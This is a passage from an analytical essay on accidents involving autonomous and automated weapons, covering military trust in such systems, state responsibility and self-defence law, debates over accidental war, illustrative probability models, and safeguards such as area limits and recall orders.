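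People do not always judge a safety record fairly, though. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in experiments published in 2015. Participants could earn money by relying on an algorithm's or a person's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would perform. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Forecasting student performance is very different from judging a weapon that has bombed a school. But the public rarely sees a weapon's error rate, and usually hears about individual errors because they killed somebody.

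Albergotti compares this with self-driving cars, but oversimplifies a little when he says a single accident led Uber to close its whole programme. Uber resumed limited testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and sold the unit more than two years later, when it was also losing a great deal of money. An accident can give executives or generals a reason to end a programme they already doubted, much as the stray drones in Latvia brought down a coalition that was already quarrelling.

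### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

According to Michael Horowitz, a military's trust in a new technology passes through stages. At first users are overconfident, because they have heard the promises and seen few failures. After failures they become distrustful and may reject the system even when it is right. With enough experience their trust becomes calibrated, meaning they rely on the system about as much as its performance deserves. The US Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode before 2003 fits the overconfident stage. The order to keep launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado looks like the start of distrust, but the Army kept the weapon.

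A military may instead abandon a system before learning how well it works. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were small, remote-controlled tracked vehicles with machine guns, and they never fired in combat. The following year Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground equipment, said that a robot's gun had moved without a command, and that after something really bad it might take 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again. It later emerged that the robots had made three uncommanded movements, all in tests before they received safety approval, and that one cause was a loose wire. Nobody was hurt. The Army never bought SWORDS in large numbers, though a lack of funding was probably also a reason.

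An early accident may reveal little about whether a new autonomous system is safer than human crews. Suppose that human crews hit a wrong target once in 500 missions, and that the new system is equally likely to be better, with one error in 1,000 missions, or worse, with one in 250. The military will cancel the system if it makes any error in its first 100 missions.

| | Good system | Bad system |
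|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in the first 100 missions | 10% | 33% |
| Chance that the military keeps it | 90% | 67% |

The rule has about a one in ten chance of cancelling a system that is twice as safe as human crews. More worryingly, it has a two in three chance of keeping one that is twice as dangerous. An error raises the probability that the system is the more dangerous kind from 50 to 78 per cent, so distrust is reasonable, but there is still a 22 per cent chance that the military is about to discard the safer kind. The military would learn more by keeping the system in tests or low-risk work, but each further mission also puts people nearby at risk, and they do not benefit from a more accurate estimate of the system's safety.

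A military that corrects the flaw behind one accident may become overconfident again and believe that it has made the whole system safe. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. They might have saved the school, but they also give staff more reason to expect the software to catch bad data, which could make staff less careful about errors it is not built to find.

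### Why armed forces keep fielding the systems

Maven's survival shows how strong the pressure to keep a useful system can be. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as it could have processed before Maven. A commander who gave up Maven would lose that speed at once, while the benefit of fewer mistakes would be uncertain and hard to measure. Less than two months after the strike, the revised American targeting doctrine still described a larger future role for AI.

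Competition adds to the pressure. Two rivals may both prefer that neither fields a certain weapon until it is safer, but each may still field it because the worst outcome for either is to wait while the other goes ahead. After an accident, a government that withdraws the weapon takes on the whole military disadvantage of waiting, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners whom the weapon might have killed. It also cannot easily confirm that its rival has withdrawn anything, since a rival can restore an autonomous mode with a software update.

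Public opinion may not prevent this. In a survey experiment published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and of using them if they would protect American troops. Opposition could weaken quickly in a war, even if it seems firm while the weapons are hypothetical.

The two pressures affect different kinds of system. A military can fairly easily drop a small experimental robot that has no powerful users and no obvious rival. It will find it much harder to drop a system on which its whole way of fighting depends, and is more likely to respond to an accident with a new restriction, a software patch or more training. An early failure is therefore most likely to end a programme when the armed force has the least invested in it, however serious the failure is.

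### Allies who share, depend on or host the system

No publicly known failure of a fully autonomous weapon has tested an alliance. Cases involving related systems show some of what allies might face, but applying them to autonomous weapons is conjecture.

Allies that operate the same equipment are exposed to the same faults. In November 2023 an American Osprey, a crewed aircraft, crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. Japan grounded its own Ospreys and asked the United States to stop flying the type in Japan, except to search for the missing crew. American Ospreys kept flying for about a week, until the United States grounded its whole fleet for three months. An ally that bought an autonomous weapon might face a similar choice with less information, because the supplier may refuse to show it the software or the training data. Continuing to use the weapon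 would risk another accident, but stopping might leave a gap in a shared defence.

A country that depends on another country's system can also lose part of its military strength through a fault it can neither prevent nor repair. On 24 July 2025 a software failure interrupted Starlink, the American satellite internet service, for about two and a half hours. Ukrainian units along the front lost the connections they used to control drones and share video. The service recovered before Russia could make much use of the gap. If an autonomous air-defence network failed in this way, or its owner switched it off after an accident elsewhere, an ally that relied on it might have to face an attack without it.

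A state that only hosts part of a system may also have to answer for it. Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, relays signals for US drone operations. Yemenis who had lost relatives in a 2012 drone strike asked German courts to make the German government act. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, but accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient connection with Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. One unexpected malfunction would hardly meet that test, but a weapon that kept making the same known error might come closer, and allies could then close their bases to its owner.

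In Leys's third scenario, robots replace the American troops on whom South Korea has relied. With no American lives at stake, South Korea might doubt the promise to defend it and look for another guarantee. It has no nuclear weapons, but most South Koreans have told pollsters in recent years that they would like their country to build them. The scenario is hypothetical, and no government has replaced such a garrison with machines, so every step from the robots to a South Korean bomb is speculation.

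The first link in that chain is also open to dispute. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small forces stationed abroad often fail to deter attacks, because an enemy may expect to win quickly and doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers will bring a larger war. If Reiter and Poast are right, an ally would lose less protection than Leys supposes when machines replace a small garrison, and a robot force large enough to stop an invasion might protect it better. The roughly 28,500 American troops in South Korea are more than a token force but far too few to stop a full invasion alone.

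Either kind of malfunction would make the ally's position worse. If a robot guard fired across the border by mistake, North Korea could retaliate against Seoul, which is within range of its artillery, while the United States would have no soldiers at risk nearby. If the robots failed to fire during a real invasion, South Korea would discover too late that its protection did not work. Human soldiers can also make both mistakes, but South Korean officers can talk to their American counterparts every day and judge for themselves how they would behave. They would find it harder to judge software that another country had written and could change overnight.

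### When a state is responsible for a malfunction

International law has no special rules on responsibility for autonomous weapons. The general rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard much of their content as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

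Attribution is usually the easier part. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Under Article 7, it is responsible even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. By analogy, a state could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that its weapon fired outside the limits a commander had set. Strictly speaking, the conduct is that of the people who designed, approved and deployed the weapon, since a machine is neither an official nor a soldier. Attribution becomes doubtful if a hacker takes control of the weapon. The state that owns it might then be responsible only for failing to secure it, or for failing to warn others once it knew about the hack.

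Whether a state has committed a breach depends on the obligation. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence. Some obligations concern only the result, so a state whose armed drone enters a neighbour's territory without permission may violate that neighbour's sovereignty even if nobody intended it. Others concern the care taken. In wartime, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and an honest mistake after proper checks is not usually a violation. A commander who leaves verification to a machine remains responsible for whether it is done, so the UN investigators did not have to decide whether people or software were to blame at Minab. They concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

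Criminal responsibility is narrower, because a war crime generally requires a person who acted intentionally or at least recklessly. A commander who had good reason to trust a weapon may not be guilty of any crime if it malfunctions. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof therefore proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay compensation for serious violations by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. Defenders of the present law might reply that states are already responsible for violations by their forces, and that the real difficulty is finding a court that can hear the claim. Crootof's proposal would still help victims when a strike broke the law through no individual's fault, but governments would have to agree to it first.

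The Commission's articles recognise six circumstances that excuse a breach, and mistake is not one of them. The nearest is force majeure in Article 23, which covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes compliance materially impossible. The commentary gives the example of an aircraft that enters foreign airspace because of damage or a storm. But a state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or accepted the risk of it.

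An owner will struggle to apply this rule to a software fault, because the owner chose the software, decided how much to test it and sent the weapon out, often knowing that errors were possible. The defence is stronger for hostile jamming or false navigation signals, because someone else causes them. Ukraine could argue that Russia caused its drones to enter Latvia in May 2026. Latvia could reply that Ukraine knew how common such interference was near the border and accepted the risk. Even a successful defence might not rule out compensation for material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

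A state that has no excuse must stop the violation, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation, which may include compensation and an apology. The injured state can also take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement, to make the other state comply. Article 50 rules out countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. To respond with force, the injured state would normally have to show that it acted in self-defence.

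### Whether an unintended strike is an armed attack

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not define an armed attack or specify whether the attacker must have intended it. Two judgments of the International Court of Justice come closest to resolving these questions.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which concerned American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports, the Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It distinguished these from "a mere frontier incident" by their "scale and effects". The judges also said they knew too little about the circumstances and possible motivations of Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to decide easily whether these were armed attacks. This implies that the reason for an incursion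 may matter as well as the damage.

In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The United States destroyed platforms after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in October 1987, and again after the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in April 1988. It blamed Iran for both incidents and claimed self-defence. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for either. It also noted that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could only have been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters, not that ship specifically. The Court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence.

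The missile resembled an autonomous weapon in that whoever fired it had not selected the particular ship. One can read the judgment as requiring an intention to harm the state that claims self-defence. An accidental strike would not meet that requirement, because the weapon's owner did not intend to attack anyone. But the Court was considering weapons that somebody had deliberately fired or laid, and it asked whether the United States was the target. It did not decide what the law is when nobody meant to attack.

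Lawyers disagree about whether intent matters in deciding what counts as an armed attack. Tom Ruys, in *'Armed Attack' and Article 51 of the UN Charter* (2010), treats hostile intent as one of the circumstances that separate an attack from an accident, especially in small incidents. An advantage of this view is that a stray missile would not give a state the right to wage war. William Taft, then the State Department's chief lawyer, argued in a 2004 criticism of the *Oil Platforms* judgment that requiring specific intent would leave states with no right to defend themselves against indiscriminate attacks. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought intent irrelevant. They held that if spying software unexpectedly caused severe damage, only its scale and effects would determine whether it was an armed attack. The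 same reasoning would seem to apply to severe damage from a malfunctioning weapon.

The disagreement matters less because force used in self-defence must also be necessary to stop or repel an attack, and proportionate to that purpose. If one drone strays over a border and explodes, and there is no further attack to stop, a reprisal is unnecessary on either view. If 200 drones with the same flaw keep attacking a town, the government may shoot them down over its own territory whatever their owner intended. Intent becomes decisive when the government wants to strike the place they were launched from. It might have no right to do so on Ruys's approach, but it might on the *Tallinn* majority's, though only if no milder step, such as asking the owner to stop the launches, would end the attack in time.

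A government may also retaliate because it sincerely believes an accident was deliberate. In *Oil Platforms* the Court described the test of necessity as "strict and objective", with no room for a "measure of discretion". By that standard, a state that mistakes an accident for an attack has probably used force unlawfully, even if the mistake was reasonable at the time. The opposing argument is that a government under apparent attack cannot wait for certainty, so courts should judge it by what it could reasonably have known. The Court might have addressed this disagreement in Iran's lawsuit against the United States over Flight 655, but the two countries settled before it ruled.

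## Whether an accident can start a war

A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may break the law by striking back, but it is much less clear how often such a mistake would lead to war. None of the mistaken strikes from Flight 655 in 1988 to the Rēzekne drones in 2026 led to a war between the weapon's owner and the country it hit. Some historians and political scientists would expect this, because they think leaders start wars on purpose. Here, an accident counts as starting a war if the war would not have broken out without it, even if leaders ordered every step that followed.

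### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about accidents has five premises:

1. Weapons will sometimes fail in ways that harm a rival state.
2. The injured state will regard some of these failures as deliberate, or as unforgivable even if accidental.
3. It will retaliate for some of those.
4. The two states will fail to contain some of the retaliation.
5. Autonomy raises the probability of at least one of these steps.

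If the first four claims are true, an accident will eventually start a war. The fifth is meant to show that autonomous weapons make that war happen sooner.

Few people doubt that weapons will fail, but the failures might not affect a rival. Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, and they can keep new ones away from sensitive borders. However, established weapons can also fail, as one did in 2022 when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan during routine maintenance. Rivals also move their forces closer together in a crisis, so a failure is more likely to hit the other side when relations are worst.

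A government may recognise that an incident was an accident, as Pakistan seems to have done, and governments that see many stray drones may learn to expect them. But Iran and China both treated American errors as deliberate. Even believing that an incident was accidental may not prevent escalation. In the survey experiment on an aerial collision, a pilot's death raised support for force even though it hardly changed what respondents thought of China's intentions.

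Even an angry government often holds back. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba during the missile crisis of October 1962. The pilot died, and Moscow had not authorised the shot, so this was accidental escalation between nuclear powers. But the United States came close to retaliating. Four days earlier, President Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb a missile site if it brought down a plane. Kennedy decided to wait, and the crisis ended the next day. He might have decided differently if it had lasted another week and another pilot had died.

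Retaliation can stay limited too. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* argues that fighting is so ruinous that even states already at war have powerful incentives not to expand it. But those incentives also existed in the wars that did expand. Kapitonenko's *Mistaken and Accidental Wars* (2026) notes that each step in a confrontation raises the stakes and makes an offer to de-escalate less believable. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which the strength of a country's conventional forces affects how long a war lasts, and with it the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

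The premise about autonomy has the least evidence. *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace* (Bratton, 2024) reviews a book by Robert Latiff, a retired American general, who warns that automation may lead to unwanted conflict. Bratton finds the warning sober but regrets that Latiff does not engage with Scott Sagan's work on accidents. Autonomy could also reduce some risks. A machine would have read Flight 655's altitude correctly, and states seem to show more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a pilot.

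The premise requires only one probability to rise, which is too weak to support the conclusion. Automated weapons that return fire within seconds plausibly make containment harder, but a lower probability at another step may cancel this out, just as drone patrols may lead to more incidents but make each one less dangerous. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the overall probability rises when all the steps are combined.

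### Accidents as pretexts

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey rejects the idea of accidental war. In *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, he examined the wars of about three centuries and found hardly any that were accidental. "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'," he wrote. In his view, leaders intend the war but not its length, its bloodiness or their own defeat. Lehmann reports in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, that Blainey still holds this view.

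Pottinger and Turpin (2024), both former White House officials, apply Blainey's argument to China in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*. They argue that a military mishap can serve as a pretext for war but not as its cause, because leaders fight when they expect war to bring gains that peace cannot. Their examples are the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane, which killed the Chinese pilot. Both caused bitter disputes, but in their view neither brought a serious possibility of war. They also suggest that Chinese leaders share Blainey's opinion and therefore see little risk in flying dangerously close to American aircraft. If so, the belief that accidents cannot cause wars is making accidents more frequent.

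Scholars disagree partly because they define accidental war differently. Blainey asks whether anyone decided to fight, and in nearly every war somebody did. Jervis calls a war inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values, which would include many wars that leaders ordered. Kapitonenko considers the contrast between accidental and deliberate war misleading, because several reasonable decisions can each add a little risk until war breaks out. Blainey's evidence answers his own question well, but it doesn't show whether a cabinet that voted for war after an accident would have voted for peace without it.

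Whether a war counts as accidental depends on the definition. In a rare case that Blainey discusses, Japanese officers seized the Chinese city of Mukden in September 1931, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authority from the government in Tokyo. Such an unauthorised act counts as accidental escalation, but Blainey does not regard the result as an accidental war, because the officers acted deliberately.

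The sinking of the USS *Maine* in February 1898 is a harder case for Blainey. A US Navy study in 1976 concluded that a coal fire inside the ship had probably set off its ammunition, although later researchers have not agreed. If the study was right, the United States went to war with Spain ten weeks after an accident that Americans blamed on Spain. Blainey's supporters can point out that the two countries were already quarrelling over Spain's brutal war against Cuban rebels, and that many American politicians wanted to intervene. But President McKinley had been looking for a diplomatic settlement, and public anger over the *Maine* made one harder to reach. The sinking was not enough to cause the war alone, but whether the war would have happened without it is a matter of judgment.

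Even an accident that only provides a pretext can affect whether a war happens, because the chance to start one may not last. A leader who wants a war may hold office for only two more years, or the military balance may soon turn against him. If no incident gives him a pretext in that time, the war may never happen.

Blainey's own theory allows another way for accidents to contribute to war. He found that both sides usually enter a war too optimistic about winning it, and some later figures fit this. Dan Lindley, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, and his student Ryan Schildkraut found that the states that started major wars won 73 per cent of them in the 19th century but only 33 per cent after 1945. A mistaken strike could give leaders another reason to misjudge their chances. For example, a stray missile that destroyed half of a neighbour's air defences might persuade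 an ambitious government that it could now win easily.

### Military schedules in 1914

People who believe in accidental wars most often cite the First World War. After the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary decided to punish Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and within about five weeks of the murder most of Europe's great powers were fighting. According to one popular account, the politicians wanted to draw back at the end of July, but their generals' schedules for mobilising (calling up and moving) the armies left them no time.

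Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debated this account in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). The historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that mobilisation cut short a search for a settlement. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its full army into the field, so every day of Russian preparation weakened the German position. Russia began preparing secretly on 24 and 25 July, and the Germans found out. Early on 30 July, the German chancellor demanded that Austria-Hungary accept negotiation. Britain was also offering to arrange a compromise that would satisfy the Austrians. Russia then ordered general mobilisation before these efforts could produce a settlement.

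But Trachtenberg doubts that this amounts to a loss of control. The governments became interested in a settlement only because military preparations made war look likely. The Russians tried to hide their early measures, which suggests they knew the danger. Military pressure and diplomacy were therefore parts of the same contest, in which each government tried to show it was willing to risk war. Trachtenberg still thinks the outcome "could easily have been different", for instance if Russia had moved more slowly or Britain had acted sooner.

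His two critics in the debate see the war as even less accidental. Dale Copeland argues that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia grew too strong, and Stephen Schuker takes a similar view. But lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe two versions of the case against Germany that treat the war as inadvertent, including one in which Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, concludes that modern research points to deliberate choices, and criticizes theories of deterrence and bargaining for still assuming that wars can start by accident.

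No weapon failed in July 1914, so the case is mainly useful for judging whether two sides can stop once they have begun to threaten each other. Trachtenberg argues that they could have stopped if they had had a few more days. If two automated forces were already exchanging fire, their governments might have only minutes to stop.

### How rare pre-emptive wars are

An accident might also start a war through fear. A government that loses a radar site to a stray missile may think that a full attack is about to follow and strike first. Political scientists call a war pre-emptive when a state starts it because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter found that such wars almost never happen. According to a Carnegie Council essay, he counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967.

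According to the essay, this is because rivals can rarely be sure whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive. Striking first is also politically damaging. Lehmann recalls that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned of the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 before it began, but decided against a pre-emptive strike and so avoided alienating the United States.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a much higher figure. He used existing databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. He classified a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. About 23 of the wars (29 per cent) qualified under this rule, and other reasonable rules gave between 19 and 33 per cent.

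Much of the gap arises because Lindley's figure includes preventive wars, which states fight because they expect to be in a worse position later, even though no attack is imminent. His databases do not record how close the threat was, so he could not separate these wars from those fought because an attack seemed imminent. An accident can make an attack look imminent but seldom changes the long-term balance of power, so his higher figure is of little use for judging whether accidents start wars. Reiter's count is the better guide, and it supports the sceptics.

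But his count covers only pre-emptive wars, so it would leave out a war that grew from a state's retaliation for a strike it had already suffered. In one of his three cases, false information also helped start the confrontation, though Egypt and Israel had many other reasons to fight. In May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, and three weeks later Israel attacked.

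### Chance in the outbreak of war

Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that the outbreak of war is partly random even when leaders choose it rationally. The error term in the title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables don't explain. Gartzke started from a puzzle posed by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to accept the eventual settlement without fighting. If both can see that one army is larger, they can account for that in the bargain. They fail to agree when something important is hidden, such as how much each side would suffer before giving way, and each has a reason to bluff about it.

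Gartzke argues that war, like poker, requires uncertainty. If poker players always held the same known cards, the likely losers would not bet, and there would be no game. But if governments cannot see what will turn a crisis into a war, researchers usually cannot see it beforehand either. Gartzke therefore expected researchers to become fairly good at predicting crises but to remain little better than chance at predicting which ones would end in war.

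The chance in this theory comes from hidden information, not faulty machines. Leaders still choose to fight, as Blainey says, but the theory weakens his claim that an accident is only a pretext. If nobody can tell which crises will lead to war, an accident that creates a new crisis also creates a new chance of war. Suppose that each serious crisis has a 5 per cent chance of ending in war. Ten additional crises would then have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one war. Crises that begin with accidents may be less dangerous than that, since the governments may have nothing else to fight about, but this reason is weaker when a missile strays between two states that already dispute a border.

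### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Much of the fear of accidental war comes from near misses, and the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is among the best known. Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system built to detect American missile launches. The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because five missiles would have been a strangely small attack, and told his superiors so. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

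Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says the incident "nearly led to nuclear war". The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* (2020), from a museum at a former American missile site, credits Petrov's decision with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies.

Some specialists on Soviet nuclear forces think this exaggerates the danger. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch its missiles on a warning alone. During the 1980s it was preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but it would still have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory. The alarm also went automatically to higher command posts, and at least three levels above Petrov's would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff would probably have issued a preliminary command, which readied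 the forces for retaliation without launching anything.

This is a strong argument against the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, but a weaker one that there was little danger, because it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the plan. A preliminary command would also have been risky if American commanders had noticed it and raised their own alert.

The danger also depended on how independent the later checks were. If each of the three higher levels had a 10 per cent chance of accepting the false alarm and judged it independently, all three would accept it once in 1,000 times. If they all relied on the same satellite report and trusted the computer that produced it, the chance would be closer to one in ten. Ground radars, which would have detected no missiles, offered a more independent check than another officer looking at the same data.

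In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1960, Thomas Schelling called for nuclear forces that did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever warning lights flashed. On the sceptical account, Soviet leaders had some freedom to wait in 1983 because they expected part of their force to survive an attack.

### What a clean record can prove

Sceptics can also appeal to the record as a whole. Suppose that researchers had a list of 300 mistaken strikes between rivals and that none had led to war. If each strike had the same probability *p* of starting a war, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record would be

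(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. Statisticians call that value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound. If *p* were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

An upper bound of 1 per cent per incident would still allow an average of one war every five years if there were 20 incidents a year. Smaller samples leave a higher upper bound, and with only the two incidents that Pottinger and Turpin cite, it would be 78 per cent.

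Real incidents are not independent, because they cluster in the same crises, involve the same governments and may come from the same software flaw. If the 300 incidents belonged to 30 crises, and each crisis counted as one test, the upper bound on the chance of war would be about 10 per cent per crisis. Governments also learn from incidents. After one missile goes astray, they may agree on better procedures or become less willing to forgive the next one.

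The incidents are not equally dangerous either. If only 15 of the 300 happened while the two states were close to war, the other 285 would show very little about how states behave in a severe crisis, and the upper bound for incidents in such a crisis would be 18 per cent. The record also comes mostly from human crews and older automated systems, so it may not apply to autonomous weapons at all.

Any such list would also omit cases, and the omissions could bias the upper bound in either direction. If secret and unreported cases brought the total to 3,000 incidents without a war, the upper bound would fall to 0.1 per cent. But a researcher may classify an accident that was followed by a war as a pretext and leave it out. If even one of the 300 incidents had started a war, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent. If a researcher excludes the *Maine* on the assumption that Blainey is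 right, the absence of wars from the list cannot then be used as evidence for his view.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Another approach, which researchers have applied to nuclear war, is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. A "fault tree" model from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, maps the events and conditions that could lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack.

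The same method works for the first four premises. Suppose that rivals suffer 20 incidents a year. The injured state regards one in ten as deliberate or unforgivable, retaliates for one in five of those, and fails to contain the fighting after one in 20 of its reprisals. The expected number of wars a year is then

20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02

This is one war every 50 years on average, or about a 33 per cent chance of at least one in 20 years. All the figures are invented, so the table also shows the effect of halving or doubling each of the three probabilities.

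| | Each probability halved | Original figures | Each probability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share regarded as deliberate or unforgivable | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those that bring retaliation | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of reprisals not contained | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected wars a year | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Chance of at least one war in 20 years | 5% | 33% | 96% |
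| Chance of no war in 300 independent incidents | 96% | 74% | 9% |

Small disagreements about each step produce a very large disagreement about the likelihood of war. One expert could halve every estimate and another could double it without either looking unreasonable on any single step. As the last row shows, a clean record would count against the doubled estimates but would hardly help anyone choose between the original and halved ones.

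The averages also hide how much of the risk can come from a few incidents during a crisis. Suppose that 18 of the 20 incidents happen in calm times, with probabilities of 8, 15 and 2 per cent for the three steps, and two happen in a crisis, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 10 per cent. The 18 calm incidents would add about 0.004 wars a year and the two crisis incidents 0.024, or about 85 per cent of the total. An analyst who based every estimate on incidents in calm times would miss most of the risk.

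The last of the three probabilities, the chance that retaliation will spread, is the hardest to estimate from existing evidence. Researchers can count incidents, though imperfectly, and study how injured governments judged intent. Survey experiments give some idea of when people support force. But a government has to retaliate for an accident before researchers can observe whether the retaliation stays contained, and the best-documented mistaken strikes include no clear case of a military reprisal against the weapon's owner.

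Deliberate clashes are a poor substitute for accidents as evidence. Israel's exchange with Iranian and Syrian forces in February 2018 stayed limited, but neither side had to wonder whether the first strike was a mistake. Even if researchers found five accidents that led to reprisals, and all five were contained, the upper bound on the chance of containment failing would be 45 per cent, nine times the figure in the original calculation. Probably none of the five would involve automated forces on both sides, where containment might depend on whether anyone could stop the weapons in time.

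## Ways to keep a failure from spreading

A safeguard can be worth having even if it cannot prevent a war on its own. In the made-up figures for the path from accident to war, halving the probability of each of three steps cut the expected number of wars to an eighth. Militaries and governments can act before a weapon strikes, while it is still active, and after it has done damage. Almost every measure requires the weapon's owner to give up some speed, firepower or secrecy, so armed forces are reluctant to adopt it.

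### Before the strike

Commanders can limit where an autonomous weapon attacks, for how long, what it attacks and how often.

| Limit | How it works | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon attacks only inside set coordinates, away from borders and shipping lanes | Enemies can shelter just outside the area | False navigation signals make the weapon misjudge its own position |
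| Duration | The weapon stops attacking after a set time | Targets that appear late escape | A ceasefire may begin before the time runs out |
| Target type | The software attacks only certain objects, such as radars | The weapon ignores other valuable targets | A neutral country's radar may look the same as an enemy's |
| Number of engagements | The weapon stops after a set number of shots | It may stop in the middle of a large attack | Many weapons can do great damage while each stays within its limit |

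Limits on where a drone may attack are least reliable where jamming is heaviest. A drone that receives false navigation signals could attack a depot in Latvia while its computer shows it inside Russia. Designers can program the drone to compare its satellite position with the terrain in its camera images and break off the attack if the two don't match. But it would then abandon many valid missions near the front, where jamming is the main reason for making drones autonomous.

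A limit on the number of attacks works better if it covers the whole fleet. Suppose 200 drones share a flaw that would make each one mistake a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher and attack it. If the owner first sends out 20 and waits for a person to study the results, there are 20 wrong attacks instead of 200. However, the wait gives the enemy time to hide, and the check fails if the person sees only the drones' own blurred pictures of something burning.

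Realistic testing means trying the weapon against jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, and repeating the tests after each software update. Random trials usually miss rare errors, so testers also need to search deliberately for scenes that fool the software. This testing delays the weapon, and the pressure to skip it is greatest just before and during a war. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what their weapons can do. They concede that a rival that learned to test properly would also field more effective weapons.

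Someone also needs the authority to abort an attack and a way to reach the people carrying it out. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no way to reach them. This safeguard will occasionally stop a good attack because of a mistaken doubt. It fails if officers expect to be blamed for using it. After Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003, an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for not aborting the missile. If the Army also punished needless aborts, its officers would risk punishment whether or not they aborted.

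### While the weapon is active

An owner can recall a weapon only if the order reaches it. Armies had the same problem before radio. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty but before the news reached them. A modern recall order needs a secret code so that an enemy cannot forge it, and the enemy may still jam it. A submersible has to come close to the surface or trail an antenna to receive most radio signals, which makes it easier to find.

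Designers can make a weapon stay active only while it keeps receiving permission, rather than until it is told to stop, but then jamming the signal disarms it. The owner has to choose which risk to accept: that the weapon keeps operating after it should stop, or that it shuts down while it is still needed. In a war, the first error mostly harms other people and the second harms the owner, so militaries will tend to accept the first.

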